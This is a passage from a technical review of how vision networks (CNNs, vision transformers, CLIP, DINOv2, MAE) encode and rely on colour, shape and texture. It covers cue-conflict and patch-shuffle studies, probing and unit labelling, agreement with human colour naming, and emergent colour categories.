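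Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images are hard to recognise by either cue, and that the shape bias doesn't show this. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 0.8, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score also depends on the list of permitted answers. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With a restricted list, the same networks named the shape in 20% of the same images and the texture in 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 0.16 to 0.40.

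Burgert and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a test that suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same images, each shown for a fifth of a second. They shuffled patches in a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape, and in a 6 × 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape. A bilateral filter reduced texture, and grayscale conversion removed colour. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each observer kept.

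| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
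| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

In every row, the 6 × 6 shuffle hurt performance most and removing colour hurt it least. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected this reliance rather than a bias towards texture.

The ranking of shape above texture is less certain than the table suggests, because the manipulations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of only 0.18, while the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Gaussian blur, which removes more texture than the bilateral filter, produced a similar overall pattern in their other experiments, which partly answers this objection.

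The meanings of "shape" and "texture" are also disputed. A curved piece of fur or a single scale can count as local shape or as an element of texture, and shuffling patches breaks any pattern larger than a patch. Kim and colleagues make the related criticism that the study doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

Comparisons down a column are safer because every observer saw the same images. Modern training raised what ResNet-50 kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%, with no change in architecture. But modern training often includes pictures with erased or swapped regions, so the shuffled images may simply have been more familiar to that network.

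Burgert and colleagues also used easy photographs. For most categories, they chose those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which probably contained several strong cues. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. By this measure, local shape mattered more than colour in 94.2% of categories and texture mattered more than colour in 77.6%, so colour mattered more than texture in roughly a fifth.

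Puzzlingly, the categories that stood out for their reliance on colour included sunglasses, ladles, coffeepots and chains, rather than the fruits and prepared dishes that were most affected in the GoogLeNet experiment. Some of these objects are shiny, but chance may also play a part, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per category.

Removing shape and texture together shows more clearly what colour can do alone. Burgert and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that they had adapted to several photograph collections. It was most accurate when only shape remained, less accurate with only texture, and almost at chance with only colour. Colour can therefore help when other cues are present, but a classifier can rarely identify an everyday object from colour alone.

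Kim and colleagues tested shape and texture with a new set of 6,000 images. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, test texture. A network's score for each image is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct answer, so a correct answer ranked second scores 0.5. On this set, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

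That near-perfect balance comes partly from how Kim and colleagues chose the categories. They picked ones that people and networks could recognise from the relevant cue, and aimed for similar accuracy on shape and texture. With harder shapes or easier textures, the preference would shift. The result does confirm that the figure of 0.77 depends on the set of images and isn't a fixed property of the network. The framework has no separate score for colour.

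The evidence for texture bias is therefore a good description of what older networks do with stylised pictures, but it only weakly supports the claim that they need texture more than shape in ordinary pictures.

### When several cues predict the answer

Nobody knows exactly how well colour, shape and texture each predict a photograph's category. With artificial images, researchers can make these cues equally informative and see which one a network learns.

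In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with random positions and rotations. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on subsets in which two of these three cues matched perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could learn the categories from shape, colour or both. They then used linear probes on pictures in which the cues varied independently to test which cues the network represented.

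When two cues both predicted the category, one always dominated. With colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, and shape much less so. In two of the layers, shape was even less decodable than before training, although it predicted every label. With shape and texture, shape was more decodable. In ResNet-50, colour also dominated shape, and shape dominated texture.

The trained network relied more on the cue that had been easier to decode before training. Even when AlexNet's weights were random, a probe could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Shape was the next easiest to decode, followed by texture. Training seems to build on whatever is already easy to decode. In another experiment, which used strings of ones and zeros, a small network relied more on an easy cue that was right 80% of the time than on a difficult one that was right 90%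 of the time. The same may be true of colour and shape, but that experiment used no images.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) directly tested which cue determines a network's answers, something a probe can't show. It used pictures of simple shapes on a black background. In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the same three categories. The test pictures combined these cues in new ways. Suppose small objects belonged to category 1 in training, triangles to category 2 and blue objects to category 3. If the network puts a small blue triangle in category 3, it has used colour.

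A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all followed colour in nearly 100% of cases. Accuracy for the other cues was at chance (33.3%) in the fully connected network and the vision transformer. The ResNet also picked up some information about size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs with different starting weights gave much the same ranking. When colour no longer predicted the category, size took its place.

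Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by how complex a network each cue requires. They trained ResNets of different widths to find the smallest that could learn each cue's labels with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried learned it fully. In a large network, many more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple rule.

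They also took networks that already relied on shape, disturbed their weights by varying amounts, and trained them again. With larger disturbances, the networks increasingly switched to colour. Networks that initially relied on colour continued to do so even after large disturbances.

The preference for colour in these experiments is consistent with its small role in ordinary photographs. On a black background, a single pixel of the object is enough to identify its category. In a photograph, the network must first separate the object's pixels from the background, and the lighting changes their values. Even when colour is easy to detect, it is a poor guide to categories such as cars and chairs. The artificial tests are more relevant to datasets in which colour happens to predict the label, such as one where all photographs of one category share a background colour.

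## Where is colour encoded in vision transformers?

Colour enters a vision transformer in its first step, and units that respond mainly to colour are most common in the earliest layers. By the last layer, almost no unit has a colour name as its best one-word description. Linear probes can still read colours from the network's final output, but their accuracy varies with the training method.

### From pixels to tokens

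*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes the patch embedding, the step that turns each patch into a vector, in a form equivalent to:

v = Wx + b

Here x holds the patch's pixel values, W the learned weights and b a constant vector. In the Base model with 16-pixel patches, x and v each have 768 numbers, so W could in principle preserve the colour of every pixel. With 32-pixel patches, x has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers but v still has 768, so some detail must be lost. W could still preserve the patch's average colour, which takes only three numbers.

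One row of W might compute a patch's average R − G, with a weight of +1/256 on each of the 256 red values, −1/256 on each green value and 0 on each blue value. A patch with 192 of the orange pixels from the first section and 64 of the blue ones gives (192 × 100 − 64 × 100)/256 = 50. Reversing the proportions gives −50. No nonlinear function follows this step, so the negative value is kept and a single row can register both colours.

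The residual connections can then carry this value of 50 to the last layer, unless a layer along the way changes it. But if the rest of the token's vector grows from a length of 100 to 1,000, later layers receive a much weaker colour signal, because each layer rescales the whole vector before using it. A probe could still decode the colour, but the signal would have little effect on those layers' overall activity.

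The clearest evidence that residual connections carry colour in this way comes from a convolutional network. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the classifier of a ResNet-50 and used linear probes to measure how early each one became decodable. The simplest features included colour detectors, such as those for grass and sky. For the 100 simplest features, the residual connections carried nearly all the information beyond the third block, with little later change. Transformers also have residual connections, so they could preserve colour in the same way, but this experiment didn't test them.

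### Colour labels by layer

Dorszewski and colleagues gave units in transformers one-word labels and counted how many of the labels were colours. They compared four networks with the same architecture but different training:

- The supervised transformer learned to name the categories of labelled images.
- CLIP learned to match images with captions.
- DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images by self-distillation, in which one version of a network learns to match the outputs of another.
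- The masked autoencoder (MAE) learned to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones.

The researchers labelled the 768 units in each of the 12 layers with CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method that works as follows:

1. CLIP scores how well each of about 20,000 common English words matches each of 113,305 images.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the software records every unit's response.
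3. For each unit, the software finds the word that best matches the images with the strongest responses. It applies a penalty to words that match many images anyway.

Dorszewski and colleagues then discarded labels that scored below the layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 labelled units per layer. They sorted each remaining word into exactly one category, such as colours, textures or objects. Of the 1,450 words that appeared as labels, 45 were colours.

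In all four networks, colour was the main category of label in layer 1, became steadily less common with depth and had almost disappeared by layer 12. The label "green" alone appeared 19 times in layer 1 of the supervised transformer, or on about 6% of its labelled units. Textures and materials were more prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals in the late ones. Textures were unusually common in MAE, where they made up almost half of the labels in the middle layers.

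### Why a colour label can disappear

A unit can lose its colour label without becoming less sensitive to colour. In simplified form, the third step multiplies together a word's match scores for the unit's top images. Suppose the top images are three pictures of yellow buses, and each scores 0.5 for "bus" and 0.3 for "yellow". The products are 0.125 for "bus" and 0.027 for "yellow", so the label is "bus". If the third picture shows a yellow taxi that scores 0.05 for "bus" and still 0.3 for "yellow", the product for "bus" falls to 0.0125 and the label becomes "yellow".

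Both units might stop responding if the vehicles were grey, but the method does not test this. It also cannot give a unit two labels. Late units tend to respond to specific objects, so an object name will often describe their top images better than a colour name, even when the colour is essential to the response.

The categories add to the problem, because a unit that responds only to green leaves might be labelled "plant", which counts as a natural element. More than half the units in each layer have no label, including many that respond to several unrelated things.

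Another reason for caution is that the labelled units show only what each layer's MLP adds to the running total, not the total itself. Late layers don't have to add colour that is already in the total, so the tokens could contain plenty of colour information even if there are no colour units among the late MLP outputs.

The labels in layer 1 can be wrong in the other direction, since a unit labelled "green" might respond to the texture of grass. The trend from colours to objects appeared in all four networks, so it is still convincing as a description of what units respond to most, but it doesn't measure how much colour information remains.

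When Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of the transformers to recognise either 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell, the share of colour labels rose in both cases. The scarcity of such labels in the original networks is therefore due to their training as well as their design.

### Colour features in the running total

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, avoided one of these problems by examining the running total itself. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised transformer. For 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, they looked at the patches and images that activated each feature most.

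Features for colours and lines were typical of the early layers, and features for objects were typical of the later ones. The pattern was similar in all three networks. According to the appendix of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the colour category included features that detect abrupt changes of colour as well as those for a consistent colour. These results agree with those from CLIP-Dissect, but a feature for yellow buses would probably still count as an object.

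The early features were also surprisingly local, given that attention can reach across the whole image. Many were active in only a few patches of an image, and sometimes in just one. One corner detector responded only if the corner fell within a single patch. An early colour feature is therefore more likely to describe a patch than the whole scene.

Kim, Kim and colleagues also traced how features in one layer affect those in the next. They estimated the importance of each connection as:

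importance = (effect of the later feature on the class score) × (effect of the earlier feature on the later one) × (the earlier feature's activation − its median activation)

The first two terms are gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The result approximates how much the class score would change, through that one connection, if the earlier feature returned to its usual level.

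For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the researchers kept the three most important features in each layer of the supervised transformer. Features for green dominated layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6 and for round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smith apples combined the colour and the shape, and it remained important up to the final layer.

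The Granny Smith feature depends on green, but its natural label is the name of an apple, so a list of colour features could omit it even though colour can contribute to the model's answer. Many strongly connected features in neighbouring layers also had similar directions, as we'd expect if residual connections preserve those directions.

This is only one photograph, though, of a fruit with a highly characteristic colour. The method scores 94.1% overall for how well it explains the supervised transformer's answers. That score is an average over feature sets of many sizes, up to the full set, so it doesn't show that three features per layer are enough to explain this answer.

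Some early colour features help detect shapes rather than colours. In the supervised transformer, colour-contrast features in layer 0 combined into a line detector in layer 1, which contributed to curve detectors. InceptionV1 builds its line and curve detectors in much the same way.

### Agreement with human colour naming

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, examined how layers in eleven vision transformers arrange colours, which counting colour units doesn't show. They compared this arrangement with human colour naming, using 330 standard colour chips drawn both as flat patches and as shaded spheres.

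The human reference was COLIBRI, a model of colour naming fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. It has 86 overlapping categories, and every colour has a degree of membership in each. A yellowish orange, for example, might belong partly to an orange category and partly to a yellow one.

The researchers used representational similarity analysis. For each of the 54,285 possible pairs of the 330 chips, they calculated the distance between the network's outputs and the distance between the COLIBRI memberships. They then measured the rank correlation ρ between the two lists of distances, where ρ is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order.

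Layer by layer, the training methods gave different results:

- Both MAEs had the highest agreement at nearly every depth, and were the only networks that didn't lose agreement towards the output.
- The language-supervised networks (CLIP and similar models) started with high agreement, which then declined steadily.
- DINOv2 showed a similar decline.
- The larger supervised transformer lost agreement sharply in the middle layers and didn't recover, while the smaller one partly recovered.

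High agreement at the start doesn't require the model to have learned colour names, because the patch embedding only multiplies and adds pixel values, and similar pixel values often have similar names. The changes that later layers make to this initial arrangement are more informative.

A layer can still distinguish colours when its agreement with human naming falls. For example, a deep layer might group an orange sphere with fruit and a white one with golf balls. Each colour would still produce a different output, but the distances between the outputs would no longer match human naming.

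Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several properties of an input. Simpler properties accounted for more of the variation in the networks' internal activity, even when the networks reported all of them equally well. This is another reason for caution, because similarity analysis depends heavily on whatever causes the most variation. If lightness came to account for much more of the variation than hue in a late layer, agreement could fall even though hue information was still available.

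### Controlling for colour distance

Two colours that look alike usually have similar names, so a network could agree with COLIBRI simply by placing similar colours close together. Igali and Shamoi therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that ordinary colour distance can explain:

p = (ρ_mf − ρ_ml ρ_fl) / √((1 − ρ_ml²)(1 − ρ_fl²))

The letters stand for the three lists of distances: m for the network (model), f for COLIBRI (a "fuzzy" model of colour) and l for CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look.

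Suppose two networks each correlate at 0.6 with COLIBRI, which correlates at 0.7 with colour distance. If the first network correlates at 0.8 with colour distance, then p = (0.6 − 0.56)/√(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09. If the second correlates at 0.5, then p = (0.6 − 0.35)/√(0.75 × 0.51), or about 0.40. The networks agree with human naming equally well, but colour distance explains nearly all of the agreement in the first and much less of it in the second.

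The table gives the results for the networks' final outputs.

| Network | Training | ρ, spheres | p, spheres | p, flat patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Reconstruction | 0.673 | 0.467 | 0.401 |
| MAE-base | Reconstruction | 0.667 | 0.455 | 0.384 |
| DINOv2-base | Self-distillation | 0.576 | 0.248 | 0.298 |
| CLIP-B | Language | 0.563 | 0.207 | 0.236 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 0.560 | 0.237 | 0.289 |
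| DINOv2-large | Self-distillation | 0.548 | 0.227 | 0.171 |
| SigLIP-2-L | Language | 0.543 | 0.277 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-L | Language | 0.533 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| SigLIP-L | Language | 0.476 | 0.171 | 0.264 |
| ViT-L | Class labels | 0.457 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Language | 0.444 | −0.027 | 0.163 |

The MAEs clearly outperform the other networks on both measures and with both types of stimulus. On spheres, the 95% confidence interval for p is 0.42 to 0.49 for MAE-base, and 0.24 to 0.32 for the best of the other networks. This is probably because an MAE has to preserve colour to reconstruct missing pixels, while a network that learns categories or captions can discard colours that don't help with that task.

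Igali and Shamoi caution that the networks also differ in training data, size, patch size and training recipe, so they report an association with the type of training, not a proven effect of it. Size and patch size can't explain all the differences in p, because MAE-base and ViT-B match on both but have values of 0.455 and 0.237 on spheres. To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would also need to keep the data and the rest of the recipe fixed.

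It is also unclear how much of p reflects human naming. COLIBRI calculates its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which come directly from RGB values, while CIEDE2000 measures distance in a different colour space. A network that preserved RGB values might therefore agree with COLIBRI in ways that CIEDE2000 doesn't account for. Controlling for RGB distance as well would test this. The layer-by-layer curves show only ρ, so they don't control for colour distance.

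Another comparison favoured different models. According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared 16 networks with human judgements of how similar 93 colours look, and only CLIP models matched the fine detail of those judgements. The two studies used different colours, human data and methods of comparison, so both results may be correct. The choice of colours in particular could matter, because *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) found that the pattern of similarities around a colour changes substantially with its hue. The type of training that best preserves human-like colour may therefore depend on how the comparison is made.

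### The object and its background

Photographs usually contain several colours, so Igali and Shamoi also tested which of them the final output represents. They used about 8,000 small photographs that people had labelled with the colours of the main object and the background, choosing from eleven colour terms. One linear probe predicted the object's colour and another the background's. The researchers scored both probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each colour so that common colours don't dominate.

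The language-supervised networks gave the best results for object colour, and the MAEs for background colour. The gap between a network's two scores was:

| Training | Object accuracy minus background accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Class labels or self-distillation | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Reconstruction | 0.00 to 0.02 |

The language-supervised networks lose agreement with human colour naming as depth increases, but their outputs are the best source for the colour of an object, so their late layers clearly retain some colour information. These layers seem to favour the colours that matter for describing a picture, which makes sense because the networks learn from captions, and a caption is more likely to mention a red car than a grey road.

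Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the tokens. For the MAEs, they averaged all the patch tokens, so if an object covers 49 of 196 patches, the background contributes three-quarters of the average. For the supervised transformers, they used the class token, which can give more weight to the object. Averaging, as well as training, may therefore have contributed to the MAEs' strong results for background colour. In the layer-by-layer comparison, the researchers averaged the tokens of every network and the MAEs still agreed most with human naming, but that test used only single-colour stimuli.

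The advantage for object colour also depends on the images. Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, trained similar probes on images of coloured polygons against plain backgrounds. Every network gave better results for the background colour than for the polygon colour. A supervised ViT-B reached 97.5% for the background and 88.7% for the polygon, and the smallest DINOv2 reached 91.8% and 74.8%. The colour of a large, uniform background is easy to identify, whereas the background of a photograph may have no single obvious colour.

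### How much colour is in DINOv2's output?

Bianco mainly asked how well DINOv2's final output supports tasks that depend on colour. To measure a unit's colour selectivity, Bianco took the 1,000 coloured images of handwritten digits that excited the unit most, and divided its total response to their grey versions by its total response to the coloured ones. A unit counted as colour-selective if this ratio was below 0.25. The ratio is similar to 1 − R, where R is the index that Rafegas and Vanrell used for convolutional networks, so the threshold corresponds to R above 0.75.

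The table gives the share of colour-selective units and the accuracy of linear probes on two tasks, averaged over the versions of each network.

| Network | Colour-selective units (%) | Digits in ten distinct colours (%) | Vehicles in 15 colours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformers | 26.2 | 100.0 | 77.0 |
| DINOv2 | 10.1 | 96.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.4 | 95.9 | 54.6 |

DINOv2 still encodes colour, since a probe can identify a digit's colour almost every time if the ten colours are very different. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) decoded objects' colours from the best layer of DINOv2 with 71% to 81% accuracy on colour photographs, although recognising the object may have helped. The probes do much worse on the vehicles, whose 15 colours vary with lighting, reflections and paint.

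Bianco concludes that probe accuracy rises with the share of colour-selective units. That fits the supervised transformers, but ResNet-18 gives better probe results on the vehicles than DINOv2 despite having far fewer colour-selective units. A probe can combine weakly colour-sensitive units that the count leaves out, as in the two-unit example in the first section.

A simple change to DINOv2's output made its colour information easier to decode. Bianco left the colour-sensitive units alone and replaced the magnitude of each of the remaining units' values with its square root, keeping the sign. Average accuracy rose from 45.4% to 58.6% on the vehicles and from 38.1% to 53.8% on cartoon faces with 11 skin colours.

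This transformation adds no information about the image, so the additional colour information must already have been in the output. The gain is harder to explain. The values are all smaller than 1, so taking the square root makes them larger (0.04 becomes 0.2, for instance). The transformation therefore amplifies the units that are *not* colour-selective, although Bianco describes it as a boost to colour selectivity. It also reduces the differences in size between their values, which may simply make the probe easier to train.

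DINOv2 did better on tasks that require a decision for each part of an image. When used to find skin in photographs, its patch tokens scored 73.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, compared with 54.8 for the supervised transformers. Its patch tokens may hold useful colour information that its class token lacks, but texture and shape also help in finding skin, so this task doesn't test colour alone.

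### Compared with convolutional networks

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units in a ResNet-50 and found nearly the same progression as in the transformers, from colours to textures to objects. The ResNet had more texture units in its middle layers, and the transformers had more units for objects and natural elements. Transformers aren't limited to small receptive fields in their early layers, so small receptive fields are not the only reason colour units come first.

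It is less certain that vision transformers resemble convolutional networks in the late layers. Flachot and Gegenfurtner recoloured the image patches that each unit in AlexNet and the VGG networks responded to most strongly, and found that colour sensitivity peaked in the last convolutional layer. The transformer studies didn't include that test. Their evidence that colour coding fades in later layers comes from labels, which favour object names, and from single-colour stimuli, which suit early units better than late ones.

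The same problem affects Bianco's figure of 1.4% for ResNet-18, which comes from tests on coloured digits. Rafegas and colleagues found about 20% in the deeper layers of VGG-M using photographs, but the difference in stimuli may account for much of the gap.

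## Do classifiers learn colour categories?

The wavelengths in a rainbow change gradually, but people see a few bands of colour. A network could encode hue continuously, so that equal steps around the hue circle change its outputs by similar amounts. It could also encode hue in categories, so that its outputs change little within a region such as green and sharply at the border with blue. A probe can learn colour names from either kind of code, so accurate decoding doesn't show which kind a network has.

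Psychologists call the divided version categorical perception. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists three signs of it. People switch abruptly from one name to the next, they tell apart stimuli on either side of a border better than their naming alone would predict, and the internal distance between two stimuli is greater if a border separates them. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) describes the same kind of warping in networks that learn categories, where the internal space expands near the borders and contracts elsewhere. But an ImageNet classifier learns the names of objects, not colours, so any colour categories it has must be a by-product.

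### Training hues that move

A test for colour categories has to distinguish their effects from those of ordinary colour distance. Suppose we train a readout to tell a hue of 20° from one of 80°, then find the hue at which its output switches. If the network's code changes smoothly and evenly with hue, the switch will be near the midpoint, 50°. Training on 30° and 90° instead will move it to about 60°. But if the code changes abruptly at 45° and hardly at all on either side, the switch will stay at 45° in both cases.

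Researchers used this approach to find colour borders in pigeons in the 1970s. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet:

1. They removed the output layer, which scores the 1,000 object categories, and froze the rest of the network.
2. They attached a new output layer with four to nine classes. Each class was a narrow band of hues, and the bands were evenly spaced around the HSV hue circle at full saturation and brightness.
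3. They trained only this new layer, using pictures of the word "color" in one of the chosen hues on a mid-grey background.
4. They tested it on 100 hues from the whole circle, with 60 pictures of each, and took the most common answer for each hue. A border is a place where that answer changes.
5. They moved all the bands slightly and trained another output layer, using 150 positions for each number of classes, or 900 output layers in all.

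Many borders stayed in roughly the same place as the bands moved. Adding up the borders from all 900 output layers gave seven peaks, which divide the hue circle into seven regions. The exact number is less certain than the general pattern, because some other ResNets had an extra border near green or magenta, or lacked the one between red and orange.

The borders weren't completely fixed. To measure how far they moved, de Vries and colleagues took pairs of output layers with seven classes and calculated how far they had to shift one layer's answers to match the other's. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on the seven categories and by 48% with that of a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands, but it differed significantly from both. The network's colour code is therefore closer to categorical than to smooth, but not strictly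 categorical.

### Checking the borders

De Vries and colleagues also searched for the borders from scratch. They reasoned that a network should learn a class faster if all its colours belong to one category. They began with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, they trained a new output layer to give the same label to two narrow bands of hue, one just inside each end of a proposed category. Training lasted only three passes through the images, so accuracy showed how easily the network learned the classes.

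An evolutionary algorithm kept the ten best sets of borders, combined borders from the better sets to make 90 new sets, and repeated this for 40 generations. In 12 runs, it placed the borders close to the earlier ones, except between green and turquoise, where the original peak was also indistinct. This is good evidence for the borders' locations, but it can't confirm the number of categories, which the researchers had fixed at seven.

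Lightness was another possible explanation, since it varies greatly around the HSV hue circle. In one control, the researchers added ten grey words of random lightness to each picture and varied the lightness of the background. The borders moved slightly, but the overall pattern remained. A different hue circle, on which R + G + B stayed constant, gave noisier borders, but when the researchers added the grey words, the borders agreed with the original ones again.

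These controls make lightness an unreliable cue but don't remove it. A yellow word is still lighter than a blue one, and keeping the sum of R, G and B constant doesn't keep luminance constant. De Vries and colleagues therefore conclude only that the borders don't come solely from lightness.

For comparison with the network, ten people, including two of the study's authors, matched a coloured ring to the most similar of seven coloured discs. Each person completed 1,225 trials, covering 35 ring colours and 35 positions of the seven disc hues. As in the network, the borders between colour categories tended to stay at the same hues when the disc hues shifted, and the categories were narrow between red and yellow and widest around green.

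The significance test in this experiment showed that the observers agreed with one another, not that they agreed with the network. Both experiments used the HSV hue circle, which may explain some of the similarity. If much of that circle consists of similar-looking greens, both people and networks could have a wide green category for that reason.

The borders also affected more complicated tasks. In one, the network had to classify the colour shared by three words while ignoring two words of other colours and a coloured background. Errors were lowest near the category centres and increased towards the borders. In another, a new output layer learned 14 kinds of drawn object. Each kind was filled with its own range of hues, and there were two kinds per colour category. When the researchers recoloured an object, accuracy usually stayed high within its colour category and fell steeply outside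 it. The output layer seemed to use shape to distinguish the two kinds of object that shared a category.

Because all these results depend on newly trained output layers, they don't show that the original classifier uses the colour groups to name objects.

### Learned from objects or present in the input?

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* distinguishes two explanations for such warping. Learning categories may cause it, or it may come from the form in which the input arrives. De Vries and colleagues favour a link with object recognition, but their controls suggest that the input matters too:

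- A ResNet-18 trained on the same images to distinguish natural from man-made scenes had some fixed borders, but its categories didn't follow the hue circle in a human-like way.
- A network trained with a random hue shift on every image had no clear categories of neighbouring hues.
- An untrained network gave noisy answers but still had some tendency towards fixed borders.
- Dividing the hues of vivid ImageNet pixels into seven clusters, without a neural network, produced several borders close to those in the ResNet.

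The random hue shifts are the clearest evidence that these categories require consistent colours in the training images. The scene network is weaker evidence that they require object recognition in particular. Its task had only two possible answers, so it may have learned less about every visual property, not just colour.

Sensitivity to colour also doesn't guarantee that a network learns colour categories. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet gave results broadly like those of the ResNets, but VGG-19 did not. Yet Flachot and Gegenfurtner's 2021 recolouring experiments had found that VGG-19's sensitivity to colour peaked in its last convolutional layer. De Vries and colleagues suggest that VGG-19's small filters may favour edges over coloured surfaces, but they didn't test this.

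### Finding the odd one out

Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, trained a linear classifier on the frozen outputs of a layer. The classifier received four pictures of the same shape and had to find the one with a different colour. The training colours were random, so it learned to compare colours without learning where one category ended and another began.

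In the test, two of the four pictures had the colour of one chip from a standard set. The other two had typical examples of two named colours, such as red and orange. If the classifier picked the red picture as the odd one out, the chip counted as orange in that trial. Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight colour names, with 2,904 shapes and both arrangements of each pair, which made 162,624 trials per chip. The name that won most often became the chip's category.

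The table shows how often the result matched the human name, for 209 chips that people had named in earlier studies. The networks' figures come from their best layers.

| Method | Agreement with human names (%) |
|---|---|
| Distance in RGB, without a network | 68 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 68 |
| Best network trained on ImageNet | 76 |
| CLIP, vision layers only | 89 |
| CLIP, choosing between eight phrases | 95 |

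A network can agree with human colour names without having colour categories. A code that varies smoothly with colour can also place a reddish orange closer to typical orange than to typical red, and RGB distance alone matches 68% of the names. Training on ImageNet raised agreement by at most 8 percentage points.

Akbarinia argues that the networks are nonetheless more categorical than RGB distance, because their answers were more confident. When only answers with at least 90% confidence counted, accuracy fell to a third for RGB distance but changed little for the networks. However, a network's confidence measured how consistently it chose the same name across trials. A network with a smooth colour code and little noise could choose orange in every trial, even for a chip only slightly closer to orange than to red. The distance between two RGB colours doesn't change with the shape, so confidence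 for RGB distance must come from a different calculation and may not be comparable with the networks' confidence.

CLIP's higher score fits the idea that captions help a network learn human colour names. Its vision layers reached 89% even when the test didn't use words. But CLIP also trained on far more images than the ImageNet networks, so language may not account for the whole gain. *Alignment and Refinement* (Gokan and Shapiro, 2026) compared 21 networks, some trained with language and some without. It found that language strengthened weak colour distinctions already present in image-only networks, but didn't create new ones.

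### Other tasks and other layers

Akbarinia also tested 24 networks from Taskonomy, a project that trained the same ResNet-50 design on the same images, mostly of indoor scenes, for different tasks. This tests the effect of the task better than comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier does. The best network agreed with human names for 82% of the chips and the worst for 16%, which is close to the 12.5% expected by chance. Networks for recognising objects, classifying scenes and dividing images into meaningful regions did best. Those that estimated depth or other three-dimensional properties were usually in the middle, while networks for two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise, did worst.

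Scene classification, like object recognition, can therefore produce human-like colour groups. This suggests that the scene network in the ResNet-18 study failed because its task was too simple, not because it involved scenes.

The poor results for two-dimensional tasks seem to conflict with the previous section, where masked autoencoders agreed best with graded human colour naming. Taskonomy's autoencoder also reconstructs images, but it is a convolutional network and doesn't have to infer hidden patches. The measures also differ. One compares the distances between all pairs of colours, while the other records which of eight typical colours wins.

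Agreement with human colour names usually peaked in the early-middle or middle layers and then fell. It was never highest in the last layer Akbarinia tested. The decline was smaller in CLIP, perhaps because the end of its vision network is trained to match captions.

The two border studies disagree most directly about the first layer. Akbarinia found no categorical effect there, and an early layer classed some bluish parts of a rainbow as red or brown. But when de Vries and colleagues attached colour classifiers to earlier parts of ResNet-18, the initial layer already had much the same borders as the last one, although the border between cyan and blue became stronger in later layers.

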